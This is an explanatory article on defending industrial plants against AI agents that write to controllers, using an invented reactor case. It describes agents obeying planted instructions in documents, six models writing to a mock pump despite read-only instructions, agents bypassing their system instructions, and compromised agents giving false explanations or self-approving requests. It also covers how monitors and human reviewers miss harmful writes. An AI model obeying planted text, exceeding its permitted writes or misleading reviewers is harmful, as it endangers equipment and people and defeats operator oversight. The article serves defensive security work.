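An article in Manufacturing Business Technology recommends the measures in IEC 62443, including least privilege, roles and segmentation, but concedes that perimeter defenses cannot stop an agent inside an authenticated session. Least privilege offers limited protection here because the engineer needs permission to reprogram the PLC. Just-in-time access would remove that permission on days when she is writing reports. The plant must make this access quick to obtain, however, because CISA warns that slow approvals can drive staff to unapproved workarounds, and the plant's AI assistant may have been introduced as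 one.

It is unclear how common such assistants are in plants. The opinion piece gives no count and describes no actual incident. Plants can at least look for them. CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and asking vendors to disclose any AI in their products and provide an option to switch it off.

### A separate identity for each agent

The best reply to the confused deputy objection is that existing controls work much better when the agent has its own identity. If the reactor agent logs in to the "operator" account that the whole shift shares, it can write anything an operator can, and the log doesn't identify who made each write. CISA acknowledges that such shared accounts are normal in some plants.

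If the agent instead logs in as "batch-agent-1", the plant can give it the one permission it needs. The log shows that batch-agent-1 changed the setpoint from 50 to 80 at 6:10. Investigators can match that time against the agent's own records and find the contractor's report. An operator who sees something odd can disable the agent's account without locking out the people who may need to shut down the reactor.

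In its December principles, CISA recommends that plants log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and machines, and keep the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. Without those inputs and outputs, an investigator who sees only "batch-agent-1 wrote 80" can't tell whether the agent followed a planted instruction or the model misread something.

Old protocols make it harder to trace a write to the agent that made it. The agent's name is lost when the SCADA server passes the write to the PLC over basic Modbus, and only the server's log can preserve it. The name can also be lost one step earlier if several agents use the same MCP server and it logs in to the control system with a single account. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can also steal the keys agents use to identify themselves, particularly if the keys never change or several agents share one. Anyone with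 a stolen key can act under the agent's name.

Even a perfect log records a write only after the PLC has accepted it. ASD's ACSC adds that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that "appear legitimate", which can delay detection. In its example, an attacker uses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

### Can monitoring recognize a harmful write?

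Anomaly detection suits plants in some ways, because they do roughly the same things every day. CISA describes two approaches. In baseline-based detection, software learns what is normal and flags departures from it. In specification-based detection, engineers define valid behavior in advance and the software flags everything else.

Suppose the example reactor also makes a second product, at 80 °C, every few days. A specification that allows 40 to 80 °C would accept the planted write of 80 °C. A baseline learned from the past year would also accept it, because 80 °C has appeared many times. To reject the write, the software must have the information that today's batch needs 50 °C. CISA notes that interpreting individual instructions or predicting their effect on the process requires a sophisticated understanding of the system.

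The agent's separate identity also helps here. If batch-agent-1 has only ever prepared the 50 °C product, its past values might range from 48 to 55 °C. Its first request for 80 °C would stand out, although the same value from an operator would not. This works for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job, but less well for a general assistant or an agent in its first week. An attacker who asked for 55 °C might also go unnoticed.

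*MARS* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examines how to identify the source of a write. Modern PLCs can run several programs beside the main control program, such as diagnostics or logging, and these programs often share variables. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a robotic arm sorts workpieces according to a variable that can be WAIT, VALID or DISCARD. Only the program that reads each piece's electronic tag should set this variable. A compromised diagnostic program writes DISCARD first, and the arm throws away a good piece. Because DISCARD is a value the control program accepts, a monitor that checks only values would not flag the write.

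MARS compares the real PLC with an instrumented virtual copy, which shows which programs ran in each control cycle. For each monitored variable, the plant supplies a list of the programs allowed to change it, and a write by any other program is unauthorized. In tests on manufacturing, chemical and water-treatment test systems, MARS caught all 15 attacks before deployment. The researchers then repeated the attacks in 150 runs on live PLCs, with the malicious step absent from the virtual copy. MARS identified every violation, named the right program in 140 runs and reported the source as ambiguous in the other 10. It raised no false alarms over 59,810 harmless updates.

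These results are impressive, but they address a different problem. Abbas and Xu exclude the malicious use of a variable that a program is already authorized to write. At the reactor, *W* for the setpoint includes batch-agent-1, so the planted write is authorized by definition. A tool like MARS could catch a program that strayed outside its permissions on a PLC unable to enforce them, but it could not catch a confused deputy.

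False alarms limit the usefulness of a less exact detector. In an invented example, a plant makes 200 setpoint writes a day, or 73,000 a year, of which one is harmful. A detector that catches 90 percent of harmful writes and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal ones would produce about 730 false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in 800 would be real, and operators would soon learn to dismiss them. CISA warns that false alarms from AI systems distract operators and can cause further mistakes. It advises plants to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones.

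The most useful evidence may be the agent's record of what it has read, which lies outside the control network. If a setpoint changed immediately after the agent opened an outsider's document, and the new value differed from the approved recipe, a monitor with access to both the record and the recipe would have good reason to raise an alarm. The recipe has to come from a source that the document's author cannot influence. If a falsified note has already changed the work order to 80, as in the tests by Watson and colleagues, comparing the write with the work order would show no discrepancy.

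An alarm also helps only if the operator has time to act on it. The example reactor warms up slowly, so an operator who got the alarm at 6:11 could restore the setpoint before the batch was lost. In a process that responds within milliseconds, the alarm would arrive after the damage.

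## The case for giving agents no way to write

An agent with no way to write can't send a PLC a bad write, while alarms and audit logs help only after the PLC has accepted one. After testing six models on a mock pump, veganmosfet advised plants to remove every write tool from their agents and to set the SCADA system to refuse writes.

At the example reactor, a read-only agent could still follow the temperature, compare it with earlier batches, go through the alarm log and tell the operator that this batch needs 55 °C. She would enter the number herself. Nobody at the plant would need to know how vulnerable the model is to planted text, because the agent would have no way to move the steam valve, whatever instructions the contractor's report contained.

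### What "read-only" can mean

The weakest way to make an agent read-only is to tell it so in its standing instructions. The model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as one planted by an attacker, so it may follow either. The blogger veganmosfet had told the agent to prefer read-only commands, and all six models still wrote to the pump. Instructions can fail without an attacker, too. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. When veganmosfet complained to GPT-5 about the pump, GPT-5's reply included an offer to "lock this assistant to read-only by default". Unless someone had changed the software around the model, that lock would have been another instruction that an attacker could try to override.

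veganmosfet calls such instructions soft guardrails and recommends hard ones, which hold whatever the model outputs. Engineers delete the write tool from the MCP server, so the program around the model has nothing to run when the model asks for a write. They also make the SCADA server refuse writes from the agent's account.

Deleting the tool may not be enough. Hofmann and colleagues put server addresses and credentials directly into their agent's instructions. An agent that had those and could run its own code might log in to the server without the tool, and the write would then go through unless the server rejected it.

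With OPC UA, an administrator can give the agent's account read-only access to every node. Basic Modbus has no accounts, so the plant needs a way to block writes before they reach the controller. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes deep packet inspection, in which a firewall reads the contents of each message and can block write commands while passing reads. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, which makes the firewall a valuable target.

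Permissions and firewall rules are settings that people can change. An engineer might restore write access for one night's work and forget to remove it. An intruder might find a flaw in the server or the firewall. A physical one-way link, or data diode, removes both risks at one point in the network.

### How a data diode works

An ordinary fiber-optic link has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. In a data diode that faces outward, the plant end only transmits and the outside end only receives, so no light travels back into the plant. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode that cost about $70 to build. An optical splitter joins two converters that turn network signals into light, and electrical tape covers the transmit port on the receiving converter. The sending converter will not start a connection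 unless its own receiver detects a signal, so the splitter sends some of the light back to it.

Most software expects an answer, however. Under TCP, the protocol behind most network connections, the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives and the sender repeats whatever the receiver has not acknowledged. No acknowledgement can cross a diode, so a plant database that tried to copy itself to the office would soon give up. Engineers get around this with a proxy on each side, a computer that stands in for the partner the software expects. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) and Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Data Diodes* both describe designs of this kind. Applied to the plant's historian, the database of past readings, the transfer works like this:

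1. The historian opens a normal connection to the inner proxy, which acknowledges each reading as the office database would.
2. The inner proxy repackages the readings in a protocol that needs no reply, such as UDP, and sends them across the fiber.
3. The outer proxy unpacks them and opens its own connection to a copy of the historian on the office side.
4. The copy acknowledges the readings to the outer proxy, and the acknowledgements stop there.

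The agent reads from the copy. If it tries to write 80 °C to the reactor, the command cannot get past the outer proxy.

If a packet (a small block of network data) is lost, the outer proxy can't request it again. Story and den Besten made 10,000 transfers of one gigabit each with netcat, a simple program with no protection against loss, and 93.89 percent succeeded. In tests with their own program, they traced 99.99 percent of the lost packets to a receiving program that read data too slowly, which made its buffer overflow. The losses tended to come in clusters.

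To guard against lost packets, the researchers' program pydiode sends each group of 100 packets twice, so it can lose up to 100 in a row without losing data. It finishes with a checksum, a short code computed from the data. The receiver can use the checksum to detect a failed transfer but can't report the failure to the sender.

The other remedy is forward error correction, in which the sender adds packets computed from the data. In the simplest version, the sender transmits two readings, 50 and 52, and their sum, 102. If the 50 is lost, the receiver subtracts 52 from 102 to recover it. Real codes do this for much larger blocks. The open-source program lidi adds 2 percent repair data by default, but Story and den Besten had to change its default settings before it transferred data reliably.

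An agent can usually cope with a missing temperature reading, because another soon follows. An alarm that the plant sends only once needs more protection against loss.

### Firewalls and "unidirectional gateways"

Engineers can also set a firewall to allow only connections that start inside the plant. But software enforces this rule, and Story and den Besten point out that an attacker who exploited a flaw in the firewall could change its rules.

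For an agent, the more immediate problem is that a firewall of this kind lets replies back in. Suppose the program that runs the agent is inside the plant and calls a language model in the cloud. The program opens the connection, so the firewall allows it. The model's reply contains a tool call that writes 80 °C, and the program runs it. The agent can therefore write even though the plant has only outbound connections, whereas a diode would have blocked the reply.

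Vendors disagree about what to call one-way products. NIST's entry for *unidirectional gateway* describes hardware that physically cannot send anything back, combined with software that copies databases and imitates servers. Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways* presents the gateway as the modern version of the diode, one that supports protocols a bare diode can't carry. Owl Cyber Defense (2020) contends that the term "unidirectional gateway" arose for products that don't meet the certification for true diodes and use technology originally designed for two-way traffic.

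Waterfall sells gateways and Owl sells diodes, so neither is neutral. Owl's diodes have a proxy on each side, which brings them close to NIST's definition of a gateway. A buyer can ignore the label and ask whether any component could carry a signal back into the plant if an attacker controlled all the software on the device.

### What the government agencies recommend

CISA's principles for AI in OT give this view its most prominent official support. CISA and ASD's ACSC published the guidance on December 3, 2025, with the NSA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

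CISA and its partners encourage "push-based architectures", in which the plant sends data to the AI system, which has no standing connection back to the plant. For data that must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that the plant audits. Their example of monitoring is a predictive maintenance system that can only read the plant's data output and make recommendations.

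They also write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT environments, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. The guidance defines safety as physical safety, so the warning clearly applies to a model that decides whether to bypass the reactor's 95 °C trip. It may not apply to one that moves the setpoint from 50 to 55 °C to improve the yield.

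The guidance is voluntary and does not prohibit writes. The agencies accept "brokered" connections, which pass through an intermediary, as an alternative to pushing data out. Where AI controls equipment, they call for a human in the loop. In its announcement, the NSA (2025) recommended pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate". Demain, chief executive of the security firm e2e-assure, told SecurityBrief US that the agencies "could go harder" and discourage AI on anything connected to OT.

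The NCSC was firmer in the connectivity principles it wrote with CISA and other partners in January 2026. It said plants should ensure that monitoring, analytics and business systems have no direct control over OT equipment. That rule seems to cover an agent that only advises on batches. However, the NCSC presents these principles, too, as goals rather than minimum requirements.

### Bad advice carried out by a person

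Suppose the agent is on the office side of a diode and reads the contractor's report. It can't write 80 to the setpoint, but it can tell the operator that the recipe now calls for 80 °C. If she believes it, she enters 80 from her own account, the PLC accepts the write, and the batch is ruined even though the diode worked as intended.

Read-only access still makes the attack harder. Without a write tool, the attacker in veganmosfet's first demonstration would have had to get a mention of the pump into the summary of the salary request, and the engineer would probably have wondered why it was there. An agent with write access also enters values faster than a person, so it could change every setpoint it can reach before anyone noticed.

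A false number in an otherwise sensible recommendation is much harder to notice, as with the falsified work orders in the tests by Watson and colleagues. The operator may never open the contractor's report to check the number.

Advice can also do harm by leaving something out. If the agent summarizes the night's alarms but omits a pressure that has been rising since 3:00, the operator may do nothing when she should act, even though no one has sent a wrong write. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, and can lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it. CISA gives no figures for how often either happens.

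The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This works well for checking claims about the plant's current state. If the agent reports that the reactor is at 50 °C, the operator can look at another thermometer. But sensors don't measure what the temperature should be, so she needs the approved recipe to check whether today's batch should be at 50 or 80 °C.

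CISA also recommends that operators request an explanation with each output. An explanation that cited a contractor's report as the source of a new recipe would give the operator good reason to be suspicious. But the model that produces the output also writes the explanation, and an attacker who can plant a false recipe can try to plant a false source for it.

### Agents inside the plant, and other ways in

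A diode on the plant's outer boundary has no effect on traffic that stays inside. An unapproved assistant of the kind Manufacturing Business Technology describes could read email while an engineer's laptop is in the office, then reach a PLC after the engineer takes the laptop to the control room.

A diode would cut off an assistant inside the plant from any model in the cloud, since the model's replies could not get in. The plant could instead run a model on its own hardware, possibly one of the small open-weight models that did worst in the injection tests. Text from outsiders would still reach the model through USB drives and vendor files. The boundary diode would not stop an agent using this local model from writing to the reactor, so the plant would have to remove the agent's write tools and permissions.

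Plants can also put diodes deeper in the network. *Data Diodes* (Niedermaier, 2026), a set of teaching notes, shows one between the safety system and the control network. The diode lets the safety system report its status but blocks any command from the control network, whether a person or an agent sent it.

A diode also guarantees one-way traffic only on its own link. Story and den Besten's test setup included an ordinary network cable between the same two computers so that the sender could control the receiver during experiments. A plant might have a similar connection for remote vendor support or software updates. An attacker who could reach that connection would not need to get through the diode.

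For remote support, the NCSC recommends brokered connections that open only when someone needs them. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* promotes a switch that limits how often and how long outside networks can reach the plant's software. While the connection is live, the plant again relies on software controls. The agent's computer and account should therefore never have access to the support route.

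Some vendors build the return path into the product. Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* advertises a device that combines two one-way paths to allow remote "command and control". The NCSC calls a diode in each direction an "anti-pattern", or a design to avoid, if software on the trusted side has to process the untrusted content. It prefers hardware that checks the structure of incoming messages. Whether Owl's device meets that standard depends on how it checks those messages. Even a perfect structural check would pass a write of 80 °C to the reactor, because the message is well formed.

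A return path may not look like a control connection. Suppose the office planning system sends the next day's recipes to the plant every night. An agent with permission to edit those recipes can change tomorrow's setpoint without sending a command to a controller. If the plant checked only the agent's SCADA permissions, it could mistake the agent for read-only.

### What a one-way link costs

Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, according to Story and den Besten. Most are in nuclear power plants and government networks that handle classified information. The researchers cite an industry report that found diodes were less widely adopted than other security technologies, possibly because of their reputation for complexity and cost. Their own $70 version shows that the optical parts are cheap. A plant would still need reliable proxies for its industrial protocols and someone to maintain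 them.

The agent also can't request data through the diode. If it detects an odd vibration and needs readings every second instead of every minute, a person inside the plant has to change what the plant sends. Niedermaier advises against diodes for remote access and engineering connections, which need traffic in both directions. The diode also rules out any task that requires the agent itself to change a value.

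An outward diode does not keep the plant's data private. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams are highly valuable to attackers, and that collecting operational data in one place can help them plan more precise damage. An agent on the office side that reads both this data and email from outsiders could follow an instruction planted in an email and send the data out. The plant should therefore export only the data the agent needs for its job.

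If a plant suspects an intrusion and cuts its outside connections, the NCSC notes that it may be able to leave a data diode running, because the diode only lets data out. Staff outside can then keep watching the process, although they should check that the values they receive are plausible.

In the example of the planted report at the reactor, removing the write tool and the server permission blocks the agent's write just as a diode does, and costs almost nothing. The diode is worth buying to stop an attacker who can break the software that enforces those permissions. Story and den Besten expect more organizations to face such attackers, because AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws that vendors have not yet fixed. A bottling line could reasonably rely on permissions alone, but a plant where a wrong setpoint could release a toxic gas has a much better reason to buy the diode, provided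 that it also closes the other routes into its control system.

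## The case for having a person confirm every write

A plant can let an agent request writes but have a gateway hold each one, so that it reaches the PLC only if an operator approves it. At the reactor, the agent would ask to raise the setpoint from 50 to 80 °C, and the operator, who knows that today's batch needs 50, would refuse.

CISA argues for keeping operators involved because they know things about the plant that the AI system doesn't, and because reviewing its decisions keeps them in practice for emergencies. It also warns that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Requiring approval for every write gives someone at least a chance to look before the AI changes the process.

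In practice, having a person confirm every write is close to using a read-only agent, except that the operator checks a value the agent has filled in and presses a button instead of typing the value herself. This is quicker and avoids typing errors, but she now has to find mistakes in a value she didn't choose, and the evidence that people do this well is poor.

### What a sound confirmation needs

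Suppose the agent has read the contractor's report and requests the write at 6:10. A good confirmation screen might look like this:

| Field | Reactor example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Tag | Reactor temperature setpoint |
| Current value | 50 °C |
| Requested value | 80 °C |
| Approved recipe for this batch | 50 °C |
| Documents the agent has read | Contractor's report (from outside, by email); batch schedule |
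| Requested by | batch-agent-1 at 6:10 |
| Expires | 6:20 |

The gateway should fill in the tag and values from the write itself, not from the agent's description of it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which tie a customer's approval code to the amount and payee shown on the screen and cancel the code if either changes. Likewise, an operator's approval of 55 °C should not authorize a write of 80 °C. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten programs for running agents and were able to test this second condition in eight. In four of those, the action could change after the approval.

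The list of documents should come from the program around the model, because a manipulated model could leave one out. That program can record what it passes to the model but can't determine which document prompted the request, so it has to list them all. Putting outsiders' documents first would help an operator with little time.

The agent must also have no access to the channel the operator uses to answer. If she approves by typing "yes" in a chat where the agent can also post, the agent can approve its own request. Glama's *otgate*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, describes an open-source gateway that avoids this. The agent and the operator connect to otgate through separate channels with separate secret tokens, and the program will not start if the two tokens are the same. A plant should not use otgate's simpler mode for local experiments, because in that mode one process offers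 every tool, including the one that approves writes. An unapproved AI assistant on the operator's computer could also undo the separation.

If nobody answers in time, otgate lets the request expire and the write never runs. If the operator approves, the gateway checks its rules again against the current state of the plant. A request that was harmless at 6:10 could be dangerous at 6:19 if an emergency shutdown has started in between. In that case, otgate records the approval but blocks the write.

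Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a gate, such as required confirmation, from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. An email that gave the operator ten minutes to object would be advisory, and the write would go ahead if she were too busy to reply.

Some systems also let the reviewer change the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the agent framework LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject an action. An operator at the reactor who quietly corrected 80 to 50 would save the batch, but perhaps nobody would investigate where the 80 came from.

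### A programming assistant with four levels of access

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, apply the same idea to a much larger kind of write, a new control program. Their assistant has four levels of access:

1. **Advice.** The assistant answers questions in text and calls no tools.
2. **Code generation.** It displays a program in the chat when the engineer asks for one.
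3. **Compilation.** The engineer starts the compiler, which reports any errors.
4. **Deployment.** The engineer explicitly confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

The researchers demonstrated it on a small machine that pushes metal discs onto a conveyor belt and sorts them by color. An engineer asked for a sequence of red, chrome and black discs, some with inserts. She compiled the resulting code, sent it to a Mitsubishi PLC and started it, and the machine ran the new sequence.

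This design benefits from having the engineer start each step herself. She confirms a deployment while she still has the task in mind, instead of answering a stream of prompts. A planted instruction could not begin a deployment without her, but it could still alter the code, and she would have to notice the altered line.

A program that overheats a reactor can still compile, because compiling only checks that the code obeys the rules of the language. Kersting and Benndorf accept that checking whether the code works correctly requires tests with real hardware or an expert's review. They also had to explain the machine's physical layout to the model, because the lists of signals didn't capture it. They have demonstrated the assistant on one plant and have not yet done their planned quantitative evaluation, so nobody knows how often an engineer would catch a bad program at the fourth level.

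### How often people approve bad requests

The best data on approvals come from programmers who use coding agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

Most of the prompts are for harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. A better test is to insert a bad request and see whether users refuse it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent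 after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this to promote an alternative, an automated reviewer that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had little at stake because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. An operator standing near the reactor would presumably check more carefully. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous, and the danger of an 80 °C setpoint is less obvious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

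In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied less blatant requests by asking 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40 percent of the time. Of these participants, 88 percent approved a needless call to the airport, but only 21 percent approved a public post that the user was traveling. People do distinguish between requests, but one that resembles ordinary help has a good chance of being approved.

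Many users eventually stop reviewing the agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, much like the engineer in veganmosfet's demonstration who had clicked "always accept". In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so a plant shouldn't take it as a sign that operators trust the agent.

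### When the advice is wrong

Besides fatigue, another problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

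Warning people that the AI makes mistakes may not help much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified samples of dark and light cells. On samples where the simulated AI gave wrong advice, participants without its help made errors 4 percent of the time. Those with the AI made errors 35 percent of the time, or 32 percent if they had received a warning.

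However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted four studies that found no automation bias, against nine that did. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. When studies of such experts did find a bias, it was usually much weaker. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result. This is encouraging for plants, whose operators are experts doing their own job, although the radiologists were experts too.

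Bad requests are harder for an operator to catch because they are rare. The radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the later cases, whereas an operator might go a year without seeing one. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarizes research showing that people get worse at spotting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. Making the agent more reliable could therefore make the operator more likely to miss a bad request.

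Most experiments in simulated control rooms haven't tested whether operators notice when an AI recommendation has been planted. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI system that recommended actions. Those with the system reported a lower workload and were more aware of the plant's state. But the experiment compared people with and without the system, so it can't show whether they would have caught a planted recommendation.

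### Requests during an alarm flood

An operator may also have to review the agent's requests while alarms are sounding. ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms in process plants, defines a flood as more than ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator. It suggests about 150 alarms a day as an acceptable load for an operator's station and about 300 as the most anyone can manage. The standard reserves the term "alarm" for abnormal conditions that need a timely response, so an approval request isn't one, but it takes up the same person's attention. With 150 alarms and 200 requests a day, an operator would be interrupted 350 times.

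*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sorting alarms by priority helps. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups with different kinds of support. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling system failure set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

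In that scenario, the group with prioritized alarms had a lower error rate than the group without them (p = 0.034). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 percent of the time. Error rates did not differ significantly in the two scenarios without a flood. The researchers compared many measures, and the group without prioritization made more accurate adjustments during the flood. The result modestly supports the idea that operators cope better when software keeps less important messages out of the way.

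A plant could apply the same idea to its agent by holding back non-urgent requests during a flood. This is fairly safe because a request that expires leaves the setpoint where it was. The plant should also limit how many requests the agent can make, since a compromised agent could keep asking until someone gave in. Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit within a run in any of the seven agent programs where they could test for one.

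### A reviewer who catches half

This example uses the same illustrative numbers as the earlier false-alarm example: 200 requests a day, or 73,000 a year, of which one is harmful. If the operator catches half of the harmful requests, one harmful write gets through every two years on average, instead of every year.

If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 200 writes a day, she spends 100 minutes a day reviewing, or about 608 hours a year. The plant pays for roughly 1,200 hours of reviewing to stop one harmful write. If she caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, a harmful write would get through about every 14 months, and the plant would gain very little for the same effort.

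Having a person confirm every write probably isn't worthwhile if a harmful write would only spoil a batch. If it would injure someone, halving the risk might justify much more than 608 hours, but a plant that can expect an injury every two years clearly needs other safeguards as well.

The plant would also struggle to measure how good its reviewer was. A reviewer who approved all 73,000 requests without reading them would differ from a perfect reviewer on only one, so the plant could not use the approval log to tell them apart until after an accident. The plant could instead copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a harmful test request that the gateway would never execute.

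### Explanations from a compromised agent

An attacker can manipulate the reasons an agent gives for a request, just as with a read-only agent's advice. If the operator asks why the reactor should go to 80 °C, a compromised agent could reply that the schedule has switched to the plant's second product, which the plant does make at 80 °C.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much a reviewer can learn from an agent's account of its own actions. They used 15 language models as reviewers, as some companies already do. The reviewers refused 30 percent of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 percent when they saw a card that the gateway had generated from the action itself. With the card, they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

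No people took part, so the percentages don't carry over to operators, but part of the result would hold for any reviewer. Some descriptions of attacks omitted the harmful part entirely, and one was identical to the description of a harmless request, so nobody could have told those two apart from the text alone.

An agent's explanation may still mislead operators when a trustworthy card is shown beside it. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites findings that richer explanations can increase trust and overreliance even when the explanations are incorrect, and can make errors harder to detect under time pressure. Anthropic withholds the agent's words from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A plant could do the same for its operators and show the approved recipe in place of the agent's reasons. Operators would lose some useful context when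 the agent was honest, but they could still ask a colleague in planning about the schedule.

### Fewer requests, two people, or a blank field

Defenders of confirmation can accept most of this evidence and reply that the problem is asking about every write. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

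If two of the 200 daily requests were serious enough for review, the operator would see 730 a year. Spending five minutes on each, ten times as long as before, would take her about 61 hours a year, a tenth of the original total. The other 198 requests each day would get only automatic checks of their values. Engineers would have to decide which requests need review, because a compromised agent would describe its own request as routine.

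But fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance for what the assistant could do, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Its members approved 67 percent of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on every request. The rules affected which requests each person saw, so the comparison is imperfect. In Anthropic's experiment, testers early in a session did better than tired ones but still missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands.

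Reviewing a whole plan may work better than confirming each write. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers, because they may reject many plans for reasons of taste. At the reactor, an operator could approve the day's setpoints together each morning, and the gateway could then block any write that departed from them.

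Another option is to require two people to confirm each write. If each caught half of the harmful requests independently, a quarter would get through, or one every four years in the example. But both would see the same screen, and each might count on the other to read it carefully. If the second person caught only a tenth of what the first had missed, one harmful write would get through about every 27 months, only slightly longer than the 24 months with one reviewer. Two-person approval makes more sense when the second person has different information, such as a planner who checks the request against the production schedule. A small plant may not have such a person on the night shift.

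The strictest version gives the operator a blank field. She looks up the value in the approved recipe and enters it before she sees the agent's request, and the gateway sends the write only if the two match. At the reactor, she would enter 50, the agent would have requested 80, and the gateway would not send the write to the steam valve. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that wrong AI predictions sharply reduced people's performance at face matching. The paper cites preliminary evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces overreliance.

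Independent entry would stop the planted write however persuasive the agent was, unless the attacker had also falsified the recipe. But the operator then does most of the work the agent was supposed to save her. The method suits a few important writes whose correct values are already on record. It can't check a setpoint of 53.5 °C that the agent has calculated to improve the yield, because the operator has no figure of her own to enter.

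## The case for letting agents write within limits enforced outside the model

A plant can put a short program, called a write gate, between the agent and the control system. The gate checks every write against fixed rules that the model cannot alter. It passes acceptable writes on without waiting for a person and refuses the others. For example, an operator may have no way to judge a calculated setpoint of 53.5 °C, but the gate can confirm that the value lies between 40 and 80 °C, that it is only 3.5 °C above the current setpoint, and that no emergency shutdown is in progress.

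Engineers have to work out the worst result of a write that the rules allow, but as with access controls, nobody has to predict what the model will do. For the reactor, the worst result depends on the chemistry and the steam supply, which the plant's engineers already understand.

### Five checks on one write

otgate, the gateway that keeps the agent's channel apart from the operator's, also works as a write gate. Glama reproduces the documentation from its repository, alikup-ai/otgate. The agent connects to otgate as if it were an ordinary tool server for OPC UA, and otgate holds the connection to the real server. The software is an early prototype, version 0.1. Its sample policy happens to cover a reactor with the same permitted range as the example plant. The sample also requires an operator to approve every write, but suppose the plant has dropped that requirement.

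| Check | Setting for the reactor's setpoint | A write that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelist | The agent may write this tag | Any write to the steam valve, which is not on the list |
| Value range | 40 to 80 °C | 200 °C |
| Interlock | No writes during an emergency shutdown | 60 °C while the shutdown is active |
| Rate of change | At most 5 °C in 60 seconds | 78 °C one second after 50 °C |
| Cumulative change | At most 10 °C from the value an hour earlier | 62.5 °C when the setpoint was 50 °C an hour ago |

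A write whitelist lists the only tags an agent may change. otgate refuses a write to any tag not in the policy, so if an engineer forgets a tag, the agent loses a function but the plant stays protected. An OPC UA role could enforce the same list, but roles can't express the other four checks, which depend on the value, the time or the state of the process.

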